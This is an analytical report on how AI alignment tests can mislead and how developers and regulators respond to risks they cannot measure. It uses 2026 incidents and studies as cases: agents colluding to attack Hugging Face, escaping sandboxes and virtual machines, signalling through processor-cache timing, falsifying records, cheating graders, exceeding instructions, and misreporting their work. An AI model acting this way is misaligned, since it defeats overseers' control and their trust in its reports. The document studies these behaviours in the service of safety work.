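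### The grader may share the model's blind spots

Most large alignment audits use a language model to grade the model being tested, and the two often come from the same developer. If both learned the same mistaken idea of what honest work looks like, the grader will approve dishonest work.

An explanation from the tested model can similarly mislead a human reader. When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's account of its solution seemed innocent. A closer look showed that the account didn't match the code. A grader that trusted the account would have passed those runs.

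Human spot checks provide limited protection. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception and the grader finds ten. If a person rereads 50 of the 990 transcripts that the grader passed, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the sample will include none of the ten missed cases.

Anthropic has tested whether Claude models favour Claude when they grade transcripts. An unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4b* (hugobowne), reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 shifted their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale when testers told them that Claude had written the transcript. An older model, Haiku 4.5, showed more favouritism. The small shifts are reassuring about bias, but an impartial grader can still overlook a mistake that it would make itself. Developers can measure this better by planting known examples of misbehaviour among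 the transcripts and counting how many the grader finds.

### Training against the test

Alignment tests create a further problem when developers use them to treat a risk. In the invented test at the clinic, the email assistant used a receptionist's password in 6 per cent of runs. If the vendor trains the assistant on this scenario until the rate is zero, the assistant may have learned to use only its own accounts. But it may have learned only to ignore passwords in emails, and would still use a login it found in a shared document. Or it may have learned to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. The test result is the same in all three cases, so the vendor can't tell from it whether the treatment worked.

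One test pressured OpenAI's o3 model to falsify a log of measurements. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, its rate of misaligned actions in this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The share of runs in which it reasoned about scoring or oversight also fell, from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI says the model might now be acting well for the right reasons, or might have learned not to write such reasoning down. OpenAI is still working on ways to tell which is true.

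Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this suspicion makes the two models' behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

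Awareness alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 36 and 35 per cent for awareness in Anthropic's audit, yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3 per cent of scenarios. The awareness scores come from a different set of tests, so this comparison is only suggestive. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the result doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is twelve times less likely than Mythos 5 to leave a real sandbox.

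### Held-out tests and the automated researchers

The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only to check the result. At the clinic, the vendor could train the assistant on passwords in emails and then test it with a login in a shared document.

The developer must not use the held-out test to choose between versions either. Suppose ten versions of the assistant each misbehave in 10 per cent of cases, and the developer runs 100 tests on each. By luck, the best version will typically show a rate of about 5 per cent. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist. A fresh test would give an estimate of around 10 per cent.

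Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used held-out tests on a large scale. They had AI agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and exploiting flaws in scoring. An agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each fault, the score came from three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw:

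share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Training that raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. This meant an agent could not get a good result by fixing the fault on one benchmark and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

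For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a held-out benchmark unknown to the agents. The researchers then chose a method for each fault, partly by its held-out score, and tested it with the auditing tool Petri, which had played no part in that choice. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which is good evidence that a single test is a poor target.

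The study shows that training against several different tests can change behaviour beyond those tests, so the models probably didn't learn only the benchmarks. But the study can't rule out that a model learned to behave well whenever it seemed to be in a test, because Petri and the held-out benchmarks are tests too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures are proxies for behaviour in real use, and they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

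A "mitigated" fault may also be only partly fixed. In two of the runs on sycophancy, the best methods closed about 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. And researchers already knew how to measure the ten faults. For a new or rare fault, the agents would have had no score to improve.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The best version reached a Petri score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The researchers sensibly rejected methods that increased evaluation awareness. But Sonnet 5 was optimising Petri scores, so the 65 per cent is weaker evidence than the held-out results.

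Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 runs. In most of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and in some it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed the same problems the agents did.

### What the incidents of summer 2026 revealed

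The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic offer a rare chance to compare alignment assessments with what models later did.

On 8 July, OpenAI began a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent unreleased model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

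METR had already seen part of the problem in June, when Sol cheated in its time-horizon tests. But how often agents cheat when working alone doesn't show what hundreds of them will do together. METR found that the agents working together reached milestones none could have reached individually, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

An average would have hidden this attack. OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them, which might look like a tolerable rate of misbehaviour in a table. The usual statistics also treat each run as independent, but here one agent set up a message board and hundreds of others followed.

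Errors in the benchmark contributed by making some tasks impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. As in the study of warnings, the models acted on a wrong guess about what the test measured.

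A correctly configured test might have prevented the attack, but the agents would have been no less willing to attack. METR found that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. The fault therefore lay in both the test configuration and the models, and earlier measurements had not shown what the models were willing to do.

METR's findings have limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, the tested agents had falsified small parts of the record. The investigators could still reconstruct the tested agents' motives from their written reasoning, but such reasoning would be less informative for a model as hard to monitor as Astra.

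Anthropic's earlier assessments came closer to describing the behaviour. In June, the company reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated that it knew these actions were wrong. Seven weeks later, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal model had breached three organisations in tests that the company had misconfigured.

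The assessments had identified the tendency but underestimated what it could lead to. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. That rating concerned catastrophic harm, and no catastrophe occurred, so the incidents don't prove it wrong. However, they led Anthropic to raise the rating to "low".

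Anthropic already had some of the missing evidence. The first breach happened in April, before Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8 in May and Mythos 5 in June, but the company found the breaches only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. The tests had already produced the evidence and nobody had noticed it, so better tests would not have fixed the problem.

The tendency was also measurable in principle before release. In Anthropic's later sandbox test, Mythos 5 went outside its limits in 39 per cent of scenarios. But such a test is much easier to design after an incident, when the developer knows what to look for.

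Fixing the configuration is the easier part of the treatment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on sandboxing alone. This makes another escape less likely but doesn't show whether the models have become less inclined to attempt one. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's countermeasures would address the cause. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let Apollo Research study whether its training encourages models to subvert safeguards. If the training does encourage this, a model could pass every test built from the July attack and still cheat in a situation that nobody has tested.

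## What do organisations do about risks they cannot measure?

A developer may have to decide whether to train or release a model before anyone knows how it will behave in untested situations. NIST's framework and the EU's Code of Practice both provide for such gaps in knowledge, but leave most of the decision to the organisation.

### Writing the gap down

In Measure 1.1 of its framework, NIST asks organisations to document the risks, and the characteristics of a trustworthy system, that they will not or cannot measure. In its Playbook, NIST suggests that they also justify not measuring them. Under Measure 3.2, organisations consider ways to track risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or have no metric yet.

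Nobody at the clinic knows how often the email assistant would use a login it found in a place the tests didn't cover. To follow Measure 1.1, the clinic records this gap and explains that no suitable test exists. To follow Measure 3.2, it might have someone check the assistant's logins every week, which could reveal a breach but wouldn't give a reliable rate.

NIST treats risks that organisations "will not" measure the same as those they "cannot", so a clinic only has to document the gap, whether it has no test or finds the test too expensive. Neither subcategory settles whether the clinic may use the assistant in the meantime, and other parts of the framework support opposite answers. Measure 2.6 requires organisations to demonstrate that residual risk is within their tolerance, which is hardly possible for a risk they can't assess. But the ranking under Manage 1.2 could easily put a risk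 with an unknown likelihood and no known remedy last.

The EU's Code recognises the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where missing or poor scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment. In general, the principle means that uncertainty about a serious harm doesn't justify postponing protection against it. The one specific conclusion the Code draws from it is that companies should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. The Code doesn't specify how much evidence of danger justifies a precaution, which precaution to take or when a company may lift it. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 gives the principle some practical effect, but companies choose the size of the margin themselves.

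An organisation that can't measure a risk can assume the risk is present, restrict the system, stop, or require a written argument that going ahead is safe. It can also combine these responses.

### Assuming the risk is present

OpenAI made this assumption about ChatGPT agent in 2025 and again about Astra in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. The assumption works best when the developer already knows which safeguards a dangerous model would need, because it can put them in place while testing continues.

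OpenAI also applies the assumption to individual alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The same reasoning can apply to a model's propensities. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and security. In effect, it assumes that a model in training might misbehave even if the model does well on alignment tests.

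The main objection to such precautions is the time and computing power they take. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored, and stricter security significantly delayed research. A developer can't take such measures against every danger it is unable to rule out. The uncertainty about Astra lasted only 25 days before OpenAI classified the model as Critical. But later tests may never settle whether a model has a property such as honesty, so the precautions could continue indefinitely.

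### Restricting access, scope or scale

A restriction limits how much harm a failure can do, so the developer needs a less precise estimate of how often failures happen. If the clinic's assistant can see only appointment times in the clinic's files, those are all it can leak from them, whether it misdirects one email in 5,000 or one in 500.

OpenAI used this approach in July 2026 with the highly autonomous model that it had taken offline. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, while this one often kept looking for a way out. In one case it found a way to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although its instructions limited it to Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed internal use on a limited scale.

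OpenAI's ban on live internet access during frontier training is a much broader restriction. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can practise browsing without accessing real sites. Agents can communicate with one another only with authorisation.

A restriction helps only if the model can't get around it. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced the number of connections that its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, which gave them limited internet access. Engadget adds that agents also found ways to escape the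 virtual machines that isolated them, and to exchange messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

OpenAI could find and fix these weaknesses because it is easier to test whether a model can escape than whether it will try to. But developers have to repeat the test with each more capable model. The restriction also leaves the developer with less evidence, since a model that has only used stored pages may behave differently on the real internet. OpenAI plans to keep the ban until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company didn't specify what improvements that would require.

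### Stopping

OpenAI stopped or held back work on its models three times in August and September 2026:

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models it intended to release, for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face and signs that Astra might be Critical | It strengthened its research environments and monitoring, and restarted the largest run on 28 August |
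| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days from September | On 20 September, a model in training got round network restrictions and reached a public chatbot | It resumed training on 1 October without live internet access |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests | It planned further training from the same base model, and has since produced GPT-6.2 Astra |

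In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the August restart date, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the length of the September pause in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The site also reports that OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command.

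METR found that developers' safety policies set conditions for halting when safeguards are insufficient. But the September pause and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision both resulted from how models had behaved, and neither required a model to cross a new capability threshold.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of alignment measurements leading to a drastic treatment. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

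OpenAI didn't need to know how much harm the model would have caused, because it could compare the model with its predecessor. It also gave up relatively little, since it already had a better-behaved model on the market. Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, as the model would not have been good for users. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was slightly less honest but much more profitable.

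The best argument for stopping an activity is that it prevents harm from that activity immediately, without any estimate of the risk. However, a pause lowers the later risk only if the developer uses the time to change something. In September, OpenAI had a specific weakness to fix, while Anthropic's recent delay has broader aims. Anthropic is postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January, as one of its voluntary steps towards the legislation Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

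WPXI reports that Anthropic delayed training a new AI model to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the company has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and fixed over 18,000 security issues. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The number of fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain, and the company can decide for itself what counts as satisfactory.

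Amodei considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI will bring great benefits. But he wants development to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

### Requiring a safety case

Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case contains a claim that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting, evidence for that claim, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports it.

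Suppose the clinic claims that its assistant won't leak medical records if allowed to move appointments. The evidence is that the assistant's account can't open the records, and that a security tester failed to reach them from that account in two days of trying. The argument is that an assistant that can't open a record can't send it to anyone, so the clinic doesn't need to know how often it would try.

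A critic can now look for a weak step in the argument. If an old email contains a receptionist's password, the assistant could reach the records through her account. The evidence about the assistant's own account would still be true, but it would no longer support the claim. The clinic could repair the argument by changing the password and requiring a code from the receptionist's phone at every login. It would then need to test the new arrangement.

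When a risk is hard to measure, the main advantage of a safety case is that it can combine several kinds of incomplete evidence and show which assumptions the decision depends on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts training as part of development.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their capabilities grow, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as the aviation or nuclear industries.

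The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical proposals for developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating and to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Developers would also track how often models recognise tests, and would set levels that block a run. Such a level would connect an alignment measurement directly to a halt, although somebody would still have to choose it.

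Under OpenAI's other proposed guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run, IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

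A veto for each reviewer is a strong safeguard against wishful thinking by one manager, but all of these reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. Mowshowitz would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff too. He wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if something prevents it from succeeding. This would be a clear improvement, because attempts are better evidence of a model's propensity to misbehave than successes are.

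He welcomes OpenAI's list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A developer could adopt every measure and still lack an argument that the measures are enough. The main objection to safety cases is that the developer writes its own and may leave out awkward evidence. An outside review can help, as when METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support one of its claims.

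The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

### Who has to prove what?

These four responses leave open what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Either the developer must show that its system is safe before proceeding, or it may proceed until somebody shows that the system is dangerous.

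The leading developers now publicly favour the first rule for the most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI also says that nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model, and authorities to be able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks.

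The case for this rule is that outsiders bear much of the harm without having agreed to it. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who argues bluntly that a lab should train its models only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. Heelan considers any difficulty in giving that guarantee the lab's problem. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards, partly on the grounds that OpenAI admits it doesn't fully know how its service works. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry.

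Requiring developers to prove the absence of a risk that nobody can measure is also open to reasonable objections. A developer may never be able to proceed, even with a harmless model, and the public would then lose benefits such as faster medical research. The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever judges the proof. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this objection to Amodei's plan in comments reported by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and fears that large companies will write rules that keep out competitors.

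A developer that waits for evidence of danger may get its first good evidence from the harm itself. In July, OpenAI did not learn what its agents would do until they had broken into a real company.

A central question in this dispute is how large the harm could be. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage from experiments if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did, but he thinks the situation might be very different if the damage could be catastrophic. This seems right, because compensation is not a realistic treatment for harm that exceeds the company's assets or that money can't repair.

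The burden of proof doesn't affect every decision. Suppose a disaster would cost 10,000 units, and experts can say only that its probability is between 0.1 and 10 per cent. As with the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a measure that would prevent the disaster entirely is worth taking if the probability is greater than the measure's cost divided by the disaster's cost:

| Measure | Invented cost | Worth taking if the probability is above |
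|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model | 1 | 0.01% |
| Pause for several months | 100 | 1% |
| Abandon the model | 2,000 | 20% |

The developer should restrict the model at any probability in the experts' range, and on these figures it should not abandon the model. Only the decision to pause depends on the burden of proof, because the probability at which a pause becomes worthwhile, 1 per cent, falls inside the range. The calculation overstates the benefit of a pause, which prevents a disaster only if the developer finds and fixes the cause. A pause also has less harm left to prevent if the developer has already restricted the model.

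### What rivals do

Companies that delay their work out of caution risk falling behind competitors. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because the race is so close. The financial cost is less clear. According to WPXI, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, though other news may have contributed.

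Competition probably affects how much caution developers choose voluntarily. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself. If 60 days are necessary to study a new model, 14 are not enough, but a company that waited 60 days while its competitors did not could lose much of its lead.

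OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also allow each company to relax some precautions if its rivals are less careful or catch up. A rival's conduct doesn't make the developer's own model any safer, so the developer may have to prove less about a system that is just as dangerous.

These clauses also require information that developers often lack. OpenAI says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A developer can see what its rivals release, but usually not how they monitor their training runs. If it underestimates their precautions, it may weaken its own for no good reason.

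Common standards could solve this problem. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they need before each threshold. As a measure of progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

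perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 25 per cent has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50 per cent has a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model is honest or stays within its instructions. OpenAI proposes that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor the model, so perplexity would help determine when a developer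 has to prove that they can.

InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could help developers agree on what counts as sufficient evidence. But if its standards are voluntary, a company that finds them too expensive could ignore them.
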